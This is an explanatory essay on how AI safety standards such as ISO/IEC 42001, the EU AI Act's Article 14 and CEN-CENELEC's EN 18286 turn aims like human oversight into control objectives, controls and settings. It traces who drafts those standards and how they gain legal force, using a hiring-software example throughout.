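# How AI safety standards specify control objectives and who implements them in deployed systems

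## What is a control objective, and who has a part in meeting it?

AI safety standards describe how organisations should build, run and check AI systems so that the systems do not harm people. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, covers how an organisation manages its AI. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting more standards to accompany the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk.

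These documents mostly describe a result that safeguards must achieve and the evidence that would show it, and they usually leave the choice of safeguards to the organisations that make and use the systems. Auditors have long called a statement of such a result a control objective. In their vocabulary, a control is any measure that reduces a risk, such as a piece of software, a limit on who may log in, or a person who has to approve a decision before it takes effect.

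### One aim at four levels

One control objective is that a person can step in when an AI system is going wrong. Article 14 of the EU AI Act makes this a legal duty for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively for as long as they are in use. These people must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The duty does not apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, it will start on 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses (Annex III) and on 2 August 2028 for those tied to products that EU safety law already regulates (Annex I).

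Nobody could build anything from that alone. Suppose an employer buys software that scores job applications from 0 to 100 and turns down everyone below 60. (Hiring is one of the uses in Annex III.) The software company is the provider, the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. In their hands the aim might take these forms:

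| Level | In the hiring example | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Duty in law | People can effectively oversee the system while it is in use | The legislator |
| Control objective | A competent person can find and reverse a wrong rejection before it reaches the applicant | A standards body, or the organisation itself |
| Control | A recruiter acts as second reader and checks every doubtful rejection before it goes out | The provider or the deployer |
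| Setting | "Doubtful" means a score from 50 to 59 | The staff who configure the system |

The bottom row determines how many applicants are rejected without a human reading their applications. Suppose 1,000 applications score below 60, and 120 of those score 50 or more. The recruiter reads those 120, and the other 880 applicants are rejected without human review. If the floor were 30 instead of 50, the recruiter might have 500 to read. The employer could truthfully describe the recruiter in either arrangement as a second reader for doubtful cases.

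A control can also run as planned and still miss its objective. The software may misread an application with an unusual layout and score it at 12, an error so large that the application never reaches the recruiter. When the recruiter does see a borderline application, with a score of 52 beside the name, they may simply accept the score. The Act calls this habit automation bias and requires that the people who oversee a system be able to stay aware of it. ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO, 2023) notes under its definition of a control that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". One duty usually takes several controls. For example, the recruiter's review does not stop a system that has begun to reject everybody, so the employer also needs a way to switch it off.

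### The working vocabulary

The idea of a control objective came to AI standards from information security. ISO (2016) defined it as a "statement describing what is to be achieved as a result of implementing controls" in ISO/IEC 27000, then the vocabulary for its security standards. Roughly, then, a sentence states an objective if an organisation could satisfy it in several quite different ways, and a control if it names the safeguard.

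A requirement is a sentence in a standard that anyone who claims to conform to the standard must satisfy. A standard can list control objectives without making each one a requirement. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, requires every organisation that claims conformity to produce a Statement of Applicability, a document that lists the controls the organisation needs and justifies including or excluding each one. The organisation compares its own controls with the standard's annex of "reference control objectives and controls" to make sure that it has forgotten nothing necessary, but ISO lets it select a suitable set of objectives, add others, and leave some out if it documents why.

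A parameter is a value that a standard leaves the implementer to fill in, such as how long to keep logs or how high a system's confidence must be before it acts without a human check. The setting is the value the implementer chooses. ISO's 2016 vocabulary had a related term, "decision criteria", for the thresholds, targets or patterns that an organisation uses to decide when to act or investigate further. The band from 50 to 59 is one such threshold.

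The "objective" in "objective evidence" is an adjective and doesn't refer to control objectives. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft European standard that went out for comment in May 2026, defines objective evidence as "data supporting the existence or verity of something", which may come from observation, measurement, tests or other means. For the second reader, it could be a log of the applications that reached the recruiter, a count of the rejections that the recruiter reversed, and the results of a trial of whether the recruiter catches deliberately planted wrong scores. A written policy that recruiters review doubtful cases is evidence that the policy exists, but weak evidence that anyone follows it.

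### Where the term comes from, and what it does not mean

The term "control objective" developed among auditors. It is best known from COBIT, a catalogue of good practice for company IT first published in 1996 as Control Objectives for Information and Related Technology. The first version was for IT auditors only, according to ISACA's *Celebrating Three Decades of COBIT* (2026). According to Guldentops (2002), in *Governing Information Technology Through COBIT*, COBIT defined a control objective as "the desired result or purpose to be achieved by implementing control procedures" in an IT activity. It adapted this definition from a report that the research foundation of the Institute of Internal Auditors issued in 1991 and 1994.

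COBIT already had the division of labour that AI standards have now. The edition Guldentops describes had 34 high-level control objectives and 318 detailed ones. One detailed objective was for management to review staff access rights "periodically", which left the period as an open parameter. Another was for IT specialists to take the lead in selecting controls. A few years later, the IT Governance Institute's *IT Governance Using COBIT and Val IT* (2007) described the same arrangement from the side of executives, who expect operational managers to implement the controls within a framework defined for them.

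The catalogue did not strictly separate objectives from controls. One of COBIT's objectives for internet connections called for "adequate firewalls", and a firewall is a control. By 2007 the IT Governance Institute was describing control objectives as statements of managerial actions, which are different from desired results. So a statement labelled "control objective" in a real document may prescribe a method.

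The phrase "control objective" has also become less common in the fields it came from. COBIT dropped its full name, which began with "Control Objectives", in its fifth version, TechTarget reports. The 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27002, ISO's catalogue of security controls, gives each control its own "purpose" instead of setting one objective for a whole group, as the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, points out. ISO (2026) has since turned ISO/IEC 27000 into an overview that no longer serves as a terminology document. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, keeps the older wording.

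The move from company IT to AI changed whose interests the controls protect, which matters more than the wording. COBIT's controls were meant to give reasonable assurance that a business would meet its own objectives. The CEN-CENELEC draft covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and excludes risks to organisations. The risk assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 covers consequences for the organisation as well as for individuals and societies. A company protecting its own accounts has a strong reason to choose a control that works, but an employer who wrongly rejects a good applicant may never find out, and the applicant bears most of the loss.

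A control objective also differs from the goal that an AI system pursues. The AI Act's definition of an AI system, which the CEN-CENELEC draft repeats, describes a machine-based system that works out "for explicit or implicit objectives" how to generate its outputs. Those objectives are the system's goals. The hiring software's goal, for example, might be to predict whom the employer's recruiters would have shortlisted in the past. It could do this perfectly and reproduce every prejudice those recruiters had. That would make it even more important to meet the control objective, which is that a person can find and reverse a wrong rejection. Changing the software's goal may reduce the risk, in which case the change is a control. ISO/IEC 42001 also uses the term "AI objectives" for the results that an organisation sets itself under its AI policy.

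### Who takes part

The legislator creates the duty and decides whom it binds. For the AI Act, the legislator was the European Parliament together with the Council, which represents the governments of the member states. Standards bodies, such as ISO or CEN and CENELEC, bring experts together to agree on objectives and requirements, and the legal weight of the results varies between standards. Researchers find out whether organisations can both meet a proposed requirement and measure their compliance, using existing methods at a cost they can afford.

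The provider builds some controls into the system before selling it and, under Article 14, identifies others that are suitable for the deployer to carry out. The deployer implements those in its workplace with its own staff. Practitioners are the people at either organisation who select, configure and operate the controls. In the hiring example, they are whoever entered 50 and 59, and the recruiter who does the reading.

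An assessor, who may work for the provider or an outside body, examines the evidence. The AUASB, Australia's standard-setter for auditing and assurance, distinguishes several things an assessor may have to judge: whether the controls' design suits the control objectives, whether the organisation has implemented them as designed, and whether they have operated effectively. A control such as the second reader could be well designed but fail in operation, for instance if the recruiter went on leave in August and nobody took over. A regulator is the public authority that supervises compliance and can act against an organisation that does not comply.

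One organisation can be both provider and deployer, as when a bank develops a credit model under its own name and uses it on its own customers. ISO names many more roles in ISO/IEC 42001, including testers, data providers and system integrators, and tells each organisation to work out which roles it holds, because they can determine which requirements and controls apply to it. ISO also lists "AI subjects", the people affected by an AI system, such as the job applicant, who does not choose the controls or set their parameters even though the objective exists for her benefit.

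### Why standards usually stop at the objective

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, whatever its size or type. A rule that a human must read every score from 50 to 59 would be useless for a chatbot, which gives no score, and unsafe for software that looks for tumours on scans, where the serious error may be a confident all-clear that scores outside that range. In the standard's introduction, ISO gives the many uses of AI as one reason why management systems will differ between organisations, and expects the factors behind those differences to change over time. Article 14 similarly requires oversight measures to match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. The CEN-CENELEC draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels.

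Methods also change faster than standards. One of COBIT's objectives is to restrict access to computers, and its text mentions dial-up connections as a way in that needs blocking. The objective still applies, though dial-up modems are now rare. The last two editions of ISO/IEC 27000 came out eight years apart, and few AI techniques stay the same for that long. Some systems keep learning after release, so a control that suited a system in January may not suit it in June. The CEN-CENELEC draft allows for this by tying the provider's judgement to the "state of the art", which means what practitioners generally accept as good practice at a given time and need not include experimental research.

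This freedom creates a conflict of interest, because the organisation that fills in the blanks often pays for the work that follows. Each point the employer adds to the band of doubtful scores adds to the recruiter's hours, and the applicants whom a wider band would have saved have no say in where it ends. An objective that sets no minimum therefore gives the organisation a reason to choose a setting that costs it little.

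The case for specifying only the objective is also weaker when a use is narrow and a mistake is grave, and there the EU legislator specified the control too. Under Article 14, when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, the deployer may not act or make a decision based on an identification until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Both people must have the necessary competence, training and authority, but Article 14 does not specify how much training is enough.

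## Who writes AI safety standards, and what gives them force?

The EU AI Act itself requires two people to confirm a biometric identification, but for most duties on high-risk systems it states only the aim and leaves the detail to standards bodies. These bodies cannot inspect a company, fine it or take its product off the market. A standard gets its force from others, such as a legislator who attaches a legal benefit to meeting it or a customer who requires it in a contract.

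### Three mandates

| | ISO and IEC | CEN and CENELEC | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | National standards bodies vote | National standards bodies vote, and the European Commission decides on the legal effect | NIST itself, after public comment |
| Who pays | Members' fees and sales of standards | Members' fees, sales of standards and EU grants | The US Congress |
| What happens to an organisation that ignores the result | It cannot claim to conform, and may lose customers | It must show in some other way that it obeys the AI Act | NIST cannot penalise it |

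The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards together in a subcommittee called SC 42. Each country in ISO has one national standards body, which sends the experts and casts the country's vote. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from countries that take part in the committee are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The experts' employers usually pay for their time, which favours organisations that can spare someone for several years of meetings.

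Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, counts 44 published SC 42 standards and 48 in preparation as of July 2026. None is binding by itself. A company can ignore ISO/IEC 42001 without breaking the law, but it may lose customers who want to see a certificate.

CEN and CENELEC are also private organisations made up of national bodies. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the catalogue entry for their first standard under the AI Act, lists members from 34 countries, seven of them outside the EU, including the United Kingdom and Türkiye. The European Commission can ask CEN and CENELEC, unlike ISO and IEC, to write a standard in support of an EU law, and can then give the finished text legal effect. The Commission also pays for some of the work. Its FAQ on AI standards describes grants for drafting particular standards, running the secretariat,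 and hiring experts where the committee lacks technical knowledge or a broad enough membership. StandICT, which supports European experts in digital standards generally, has paid out over €7 million to more than 900 people.

A provider may ignore even a European standard that has this legal effect, but it must still obey the AI Act and convince the authorities by other means that it does. If the authorities fine the provider, it is for breaking the Act.

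NIST, the US standards institute, is part of the Department of Commerce and doesn't regulate companies. It published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 after several rounds of public comment, without a vote, and makes it available for free. A federal agency, state legislature or large customer can make the framework matter more by referring to it in a rule or contract, but the obligation then comes from that rule or contract.

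The president can direct NIST's work by executive order, as Executive Order 14409 did in June 2026. Such an order instructs federal agencies, and the next president can undo it. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* gives the example of Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which is no longer in force. Its most detailed provisions were about testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities. In autumn 2026, another order replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in the names of agencies. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) became CAISSI, but its guidance is still not regulation.

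An American employer that uses the hiring software from the earlier example still faces binding law, but the law contains little about AI. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids hiring practices that produce unjustified disparities between groups. According to Just Security, the technical content of that ban comes from 1978 federal guidelines, which set out how to measure pass rates by group, how large a difference counts as a problem, and what kind of study shows that a test predicts job performance. The guidelines were written with paper-and-pencil tests in mind. Neither Congress nor the federal agency that enforces Title VII has written an equivalent for machine learning, so companies that run AI hiring tools decide for themselves what an adequate test is.

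### From a request to a legal effect

The EU has a formal process for translating legal duties into technical standards. Since 1985, its product laws have set out "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to harmonised standards, as the European Commission explained in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. The first AI standard to complete this process was EN 18286:2026, on quality management.

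The process starts with a standardisation request, a formal order for standards on named subjects. The European Commission sent its first AI request to CEN and CENELEC in 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal. In 2025 it replaced that request with C(2025) 3871, which covers the high-risk requirements of the Act as adopted. The Commission asked for standards in ten areas: risk management, datasets, record keeping, transparency towards users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. CEN and CENELEC must report every six months on their progress and on how they have involved small companies and groups that represent the public.

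JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Experts join through their national standards bodies. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers. They can attend meetings and explain what the law requires, but they cannot vote and do not write the text. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the existing drafts. They found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together, and told the committee what the Commission expected.

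A finished draft then goes out for public enquiry. National bodies collect comments in their own countries, and any stakeholder can submit them. The enquiry draft of EN 18286 dates from October 2025. According to CEN, the members' formal vote closed on 11 June 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* dates the adoption to 12 July, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication at the end of that month.

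At that point EN 18286 was a European standard with no special legal effect. The Commission still had to assess whether the text reflected the law and met the terms of the request. It reviews standards against a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC, which covers, for example, whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether someone else could repeat the tests and get the same result. For many other product laws the Commission can hire outside consultants to do this review, but for AI it decided to rely on its own staff. If satisfied, the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. It did so for EN 18286 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and Digital Policy Alert records that the standard became applicable under that decision on 14 October 2026. That was about three years and five months after the first request.

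Publication of the reference creates the presumption of conformity, which means that a provider that meets the standard counts as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to prove otherwise. Suppose an inspector doubts that the hiring software company has a proper procedure for handling complaints. If the company follows EN 18286, the inspector has to show where the procedure falls short of the Act, but if the company invented its own quality system, it has to persuade the inspector that the system is good enough.

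An authority can still disprove a manufacturer's compliance in a particular case, so the Commission's reply to the Ombudsman goes too far when it describes manufacturers who rely on such standards as "automatically deemed compliant". The European Parliament or a member state can also object formally that a standard does not entirely satisfy the requirements it is supposed to cover. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference to the standard, and withdrawal ends its legal effect for everyone.

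### What EN 18286 covers

EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, meaning the policies and procedures a company uses to make sure it complies with the law. In the enquiry draft, "quality" means compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers. The draft has clauses on the company's compliance strategy, data management, suppliers, changes to the AI system, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. Companies that already have a quality system, as medical device makers commonly do, can build the new requirements into it.

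The Commission prefers to use international standards where it can, so it considered ISO/IEC 42001, an existing standard for AI management, for Article 17. It rejected the standard because "risk" means different things in the standard and the Act, and because their management systems have different purposes. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore gives a provider no presumption of conformity with Article 17, although much of the work done to obtain it may be useful. The enquiry draft of EN 18286 has an annex that matches its clauses with those of ISO/IEC 42001 for companies that want to use both.

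Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, makes clear that the presumption covers only Article 17. EN 18286 touches on many other subjects, including human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), which presents the consumer body ANEC's part in the work. But following a procedure for designing human oversight doesn't guarantee that the oversight works. The hiring software company could follow EN 18286 in every detail and still sell software that gives a recruiter no practical way to find a wrong rejection. It would have the presumption for its quality system but would still have to show, without the help of a harmonised standard, that the software meets Article 14. The employer gets nothing directly from EN 18286, because the standard is for organisations that provide AI systems and the employer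 only uses one.

The Commission's own checklist points to the same weakness. In it, the Commission prefers requirements about a product's design and properties to requirements about a company's competence or resources. The enquiry draft of EN 18286 has clauses on both competence and resources. These were hard to avoid, because Article 17 imposes a duty about how a company is organised. But as a result, conformity with EN 18286 is mainly evidence about the company, and only indirect evidence of its software's quality.

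### Why the other standards are late

CEN and CENELEC missed their August 2025 deadline for the AI Act standards. At the time, the Act's high-risk duties for the sensitive uses in Annex III were due to start in August 2026, so providers might have to comply without any harmonised standard.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures, which aimed to make the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two main changes. JTC 21 was to set up a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. A draft that did well in the public enquiry could also skip the formal vote and go straight to publication.

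The shortcut reduces the influence of everyone outside the small group. The working groups, which normally do the drafting, receive these six texts for information and final comments after the group has written them. If a draft skips the formal vote, CEN and CENELEC deal with the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard. A trade union might report a loophole in the oversight draft during the enquiry and still see the standard published with it. The Commission could refuse to publish the reference, but that would add to the delay the package was meant to shorten, so it would be under pressure to accept a flawed text.

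CEN and CENELEC reply that the measure is temporary, that they consulted the organisations representing consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment, and that the enquiry remains open to all national members and stakeholders. This reply addresses the charge of secrecy better than the charge of lost influence, because people have much less influence when their comments cannot change the current text. EN 18286 did go through a formal vote, so its history does not show how well the shortcut works.

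In June 2026 the European Parliament and Council of the EU (2026) responded to the delay by adopting a regulation amending the AI Act. The regulation moved the Annex III duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 and the Annex I duties from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The other drafts have further to go than EN 18286. Portail Qualité's list gave these positions in July 2026:

| Subject of the duty | Article of the AI Act | Main document | Position in July 2026 |
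|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 | Published |
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | In preparation |
| Datasets | 10 | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias | In preparation |
| Record keeping | 12 | prEN 18229-1 | In preparation |
| Transparency | 13 | prEN 18229-2 | In preparation |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 | In preparation |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | In preparation |
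| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 | In preparation |

"prEN" marks a draft European standard. Accuracy and robustness, which Article 15 also covers, fit less neatly into the table. One listed draft, prEN 18281, deals with how to evaluate accuracy, but only for computer vision.

EN 18286 took about a year to get from its enquiry draft to the Official Journal. At the same pace, the risk management standard, whose draft went out for comment in May 2026, would be published there around May 2027, about seven months before the first high-risk duties begin. A draft that entered its enquiry at the end of 2026 would be published at about the time those duties begin. Skipping the formal vote could save some time, but a critical review by the Commission could add more. Companies also have to change their systems once they know what the final text requires, so even the new timetable leaves them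 little time.

Until the standards exist, each provider defines compliance for itself. Just Security argues that providers are in effect setting the standard, because courts and regulators will look at their documentation when the first cases arrive and may have nothing to compare it with. As an example of what can go wrong, it cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used an algorithm to score benefit claims for fraud risk and wrongly accused about 26,000 families, many with immigrant backgrounds. No published standard set an acceptable error rate or defined adequate human review, so nothing outside the authority forced a correction while the harm was growing.

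I would not put the whole of that scandal down to a missing standard, 

since a published error rate helps only if somebody checks the algorithm against it. But the authority would at least have had a figure to answer for. The postponement also weakens the legal side of Just Security's argument for now, because providers do not have to certify anything under the high-risk rules before December 2027. For the people whom these systems assess in the meantime, it means a longer wait for the Act's protection.

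### Should standards bodies settle questions of fundamental rights?

Harmonised standards traditionally covered matters such as the strength of building materials or the safety of toys. The AI Act also uses them to protect fundamental rights, such as freedom from discrimination. In a written answer to Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates corporate lobbying, the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that this "might appear as a new challenge".

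Critics of standards bodies point out that some technical choices are also choices about rights. Suppose hiring software rejects 60% of men and 70% of women. Someone has to decide whether the ten-point gap is acceptable, and whether it matters that the women had less experience on average. A statistician can measure the gap but has no special authority to say how much of it the law should tolerate. *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, argues that standards bodies seem to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to make such decisions. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, recommends that EU law keep standards out of certain areas, including the definition of ethical values and fundamental rights, and that legislators write laws with enough substance to leave standards bodies little room for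 interpretation.

The critics also object to who drafts the standards. Euronews (2025) reported that Corporate Europe Observatory had counted the 143 members of JTC 21 and found that 55% represented companies (54 members) or consultancies (24). Nearly a quarter of these worked for US companies, including four each from Microsoft and IBM. Civil society accounted for 9% of the committee.

In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission cites a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025. According to the questionnaire, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. The two results are hard to reconcile, but the categories may explain part of the difference. A self-employed consultant could appear under "consultancies" in one count and under "independents" in the other. The Commission cannot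 settle the matter from the committee's membership list, which gives the national body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer.

The Commission defends a large role for industry on the grounds that turning a legal requirement into a technical specification takes people who know how the systems work, and that companies are the main users of the result. It also points to the four organisations that EU law recognises as representatives of other interests: Small Business Standards, ANEC for consumers, ECOS for the environment and the European Trade Union Confederation. Small Business Standards chairs the working group responsible for the risk management, quality management and conformity assessment standards, and the trade unions lead the task group on inclusiveness. The EU gives the four organisations a total of about €4.2 million a year, which must cover their work on standards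 in every subject. The Commission concedes that they still struggle with the length and cost of the process and with a shortage of specialised skills.

A seat on the committee gives these groups a say, but it does not answer Galvagna's point about legitimacy, because even a perfectly balanced committee would still be a private body deciding how much discrimination is too much. The Commission's better answer is that the legislator has already set the requirement, that the Commission checks each standard against it, and that Parliament and the member states can object afterwards. This answer is more reassuring when the legislator's requirement is precise. If the Act contains no figure for an acceptable gap between men and women, the Commission has little to compare the standard's figure with.

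BEUC's remedy would keep standards bodies away from a question without ensuring that Parliament answers it. In the draft risk management standard, CEN and CENELEC already leave the acceptable level of risk to the provider. If Parliament did not act in the hiring example, the software company would decide about the ten-point gap, and it is even less representative than JTC 21. The enquiry draft of EN 18286 opens up such decisions a little by describing how a provider can consult the people its system affects about their fundamental rights. However, the description is in an "informative" annex, which offers guidance and imposes no requirements.

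### How public does the drafting have to be?

Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice partly determine whether outsiders can follow these decisions. *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14), decided in October 2016, arose from an Irish dispute about defective building stone. The Court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Official Journal publishes its reference, even though a private body wrote it. One of its reasons was that the Commission closely supervises the process. In *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P), decided in March 2024, two non-profit organisations wanted free access to harmonised standards that the Commission had refused to release because of copyright. The Court ruled for the organisations because people have an overriding public interest in being able to read the law that applies to them, including harmonised standards.

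Fortuna (2024) reported that the ruling could damage the standards bodies' lucrative business of selling these texts. If anyone can obtain a harmonised standard for free, someone else has to pay for the work that sales now support, most likely the EU budget or the companies that already supply most of the experts.

To see how the standards are made, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission in May 2025 for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of one of its working groups. The Commission replied in August that it did not hold these documents. CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to participating organisations, and their code of conduct expects participants not to reveal who else was involved when they pass on information from outside the official minutes. The Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. In her opening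 letter of September 2025, Anjinho (2025) asked the Commission how it monitors the work on AI standards and, in particular, how it could deny responsibility for the standards' content when the Court had described its duty as one of "detailed monitoring".

The Commission accepted the duty to monitor but argued that a standard has no legal effect and is not part of EU law until it is published in the Official Journal, so the Court's reasoning about access does not apply to drafts or minutes. It also said it would have to refuse to release them because doing so would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. On this reading, the public has had a right of access to EN 18286 since October 2026 but no right to learn how its drafters arrived at the text.

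The Commission's distinction has some basis in the rulings, which concerned finished standards, but it fits less well with the reason for public access. Someone who reads the final text cannot tell whether a company proposed a weak clause or whether a consumer group objected to it, and by then the clause already has legal effect. Another argument for confidentiality, unrelated to sales, is that experts may speak more freely about the faults of their employers' products if nobody will quote them. Publishing members' names and affiliations, but not who said what, would address much of the complaint and inhibit experts less than a full record would.

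In a letter of 30 April 2026, European Ombudsman Anjinho noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). She asked for a meeting to find out what legal means the Commission has to demand more openness from the standards bodies. On 27 November 2026, six weeks after EN 18286 gained its legal effect, she asked the Commission to improve transparency around the development of the AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). She addressed the Commission because her powers cover EU institutions, not private organisations such as CEN and CENELEC. The Commission can decline her requests because they are not legally binding.

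## How does a standard turn an aim into something that can be checked?

An assessor cannot check an aim such as "people can oversee the system" until someone defines what counts as achieving it. Standards bodies have four main ways of defining this. They can require an organisation to follow a process, offer it a list of controls to choose from, write a rule with blanks for it to fill in, or set a number it has to reach.

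### Requiring a process

prEN 18228, the draft European standard on risk management, consists mainly of steps that a provider has to go through. CEN-CENELEC based it on the principles of product safety, and took its definition of a "risk management file" (the records that the process produces) from the standard for medical devices. Risk in the draft has two components: the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm.

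The provider's management first adopts a policy for deciding how much risk is too much, and the provider then sets criteria under that policy. The criteria must be objective, so "risks should be low" would presumably fail, while "no more than 3 in 100 unreviewed rejections are wrong" could pass.

The next step is risk analysis. The provider establishes what the system is for, based partly on the claims in its instructions and advertising, and how people might foreseeably misuse it, deliberately or not. For example, an employer might use hiring software to decide whom to promote. The provider then identifies hazards, works out how each could lead to harm, and estimates the risk. One hazard is that the hiring software reads unusual page layouts badly. The harm occurs when it misreads a good application and the applicant loses the chance of a job.

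The provider evaluates these estimates to see which risks it has to reduce. After a clause on testing, including tests under real-world conditions, the draft sets out a hierarchy of risk control measures. In product safety, such a hierarchy normally puts removing the hazard by design first, protective measures second and warnings to users last. Article 9 of the AI Act has a similar order. So the software company should try to make the program read unusual layouts correctly before it asks recruiters to watch out for them. The company then implements the measures, verifies them and judges the remaining risk, repeating the cycle for as long as the system exists.

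The provider still decides how much risk to accept, because the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Suppose, as before, that the software rejects 880 applicants whose applications no recruiter reads. In a test, experienced recruiters read a random 400 of those applications and judge that 10 of them, or 2.5%, deserved an interview. At that rate, about 22 of the 880 rejections would be wrong. A company whose criterion is 3% can stop there, but one whose criterion is 1% has to do more, for instance by sending more low scores to a recruiter. Either company could claim to conform, because both have followed the process.

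An assessor can check that the criteria exist, that the company measured the risk sensibly, and that it acted on the result. Showing that 3% is too lenient is harder. The draft helps a little because providers are expected to take the state of the art into account, and a company would struggle to defend 3% if its competitors routinely achieved 1%. CEN and CENELEC have also written annexes on setting criteria for interferences with fundamental rights and on the evidence behind the criteria, but these are only informative.

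### Offering a list

ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology*, 2023) also starts from the organisation's own view of acceptable risk, but adds a catalogue of controls in Annex A. Under the standard's risk treatment clause, the organisation works out which controls it needs before checking them against the annex. If it worked from the annex alone, it might adopt every control listed and still miss a danger specific to its own system.

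The annex contains 38 controls, going by the full annex in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), an Indian edition of the standard with identical text. The controls are in nine groups and have ten control objectives, one for each group except the life cycle group, which has two. Secondary sources give other totals. GSDC's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Primer*, from a training company, has 37 controls, and Bastion, a compliance vendor, has 39.

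| Group | Controls | What one of them requires |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | Review the AI policy at planned intervals |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Set up a process for reporting concerns |
| Resources | 5 | Document the data resources that the system uses |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Assess and document potential impacts on individuals |
| Life cycle | 9 | Decide when to keep event logs, at a minimum while the system is in use |
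| Data | 5 | Define a process for recording where data came from |
| Information for interested parties | 4 | Give them a way to report adverse impacts |
| Use | 3 | Make sure that people use the system as intended |
| Third parties and customers | 3 | Allocate responsibilities between the organisation, its suppliers and others |

These controls are broad, and 25 of the 38 require the organisation to document something. The control on verification and validation, for example, requires the organisation to define and document its measures and specify criteria for using them, but supplies no criteria itself. None of the 38 mentions human oversight by name. The employer in the hiring example could put its second reader under the control on "processes for responsible use", or add a separate control for it. Annex B gives guidance on implementing each control, but an organisation need not justify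 which parts of the guidance it follows.

The organisation must justify its choice of controls in the Statement of Applicability. It can exclude a control because its risk assessment shows no need for it, or because no law or other external rule requires it. The employer might exclude the control on documenting a system's design, since it bought the software and did not design it. It would have more trouble excluding the control on intended use, because its own recruiters could easily misuse the software. Designated managers then approve the risk treatment plan and accept the remaining risks.

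Two organisations with the same certificate can therefore have quite different controls. Someone who wants to know what a certified company does also needs its Statement of Applicability. A rejected applicant might not be able to see it, because ISO/IEC requires an organisation to make its necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate".

### Leaving blanks to fill in

NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls for US federal systems, which other organisations also use. Many of its controls contain blanks, which NIST calls organisation-defined parameters. Control AU-11 covers how long to keep audit records, the logs of who did what on a system. An organisation must keep them for an "organization-defined time period consistent with records retention policy", as quoted in myctrl.tools' *AU-11 Audit Record Retention*, so that it can investigate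 incidents and meet its other duties to retain information.

Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *AU-11 Audit Record Retention* fills the blank with at least 365 days. An assessor can check this quickly by asking for a log from eleven months ago. But another organisation could choose 90 days, and the assessor would find that it conforms too. If the employer in the hiring example chose 90 days, and an applicant learned after six months that the software had been faulty, nobody could look up how it had scored her.

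An authority can set the value that a standard leaves blank, or at least a minimum, for everyone it supervises. For example, a rule in myctrl.tools' *5.4.6 Audit Record Retention* requires agencies that handle criminal justice data to keep audit records for at least one year, and longer if they still need them. The AI Act sets a minimum of six months for the logs of high-risk systems. A minimum lets organisations adapt the value to their needs but prevents them from choosing one that makes the control useless.

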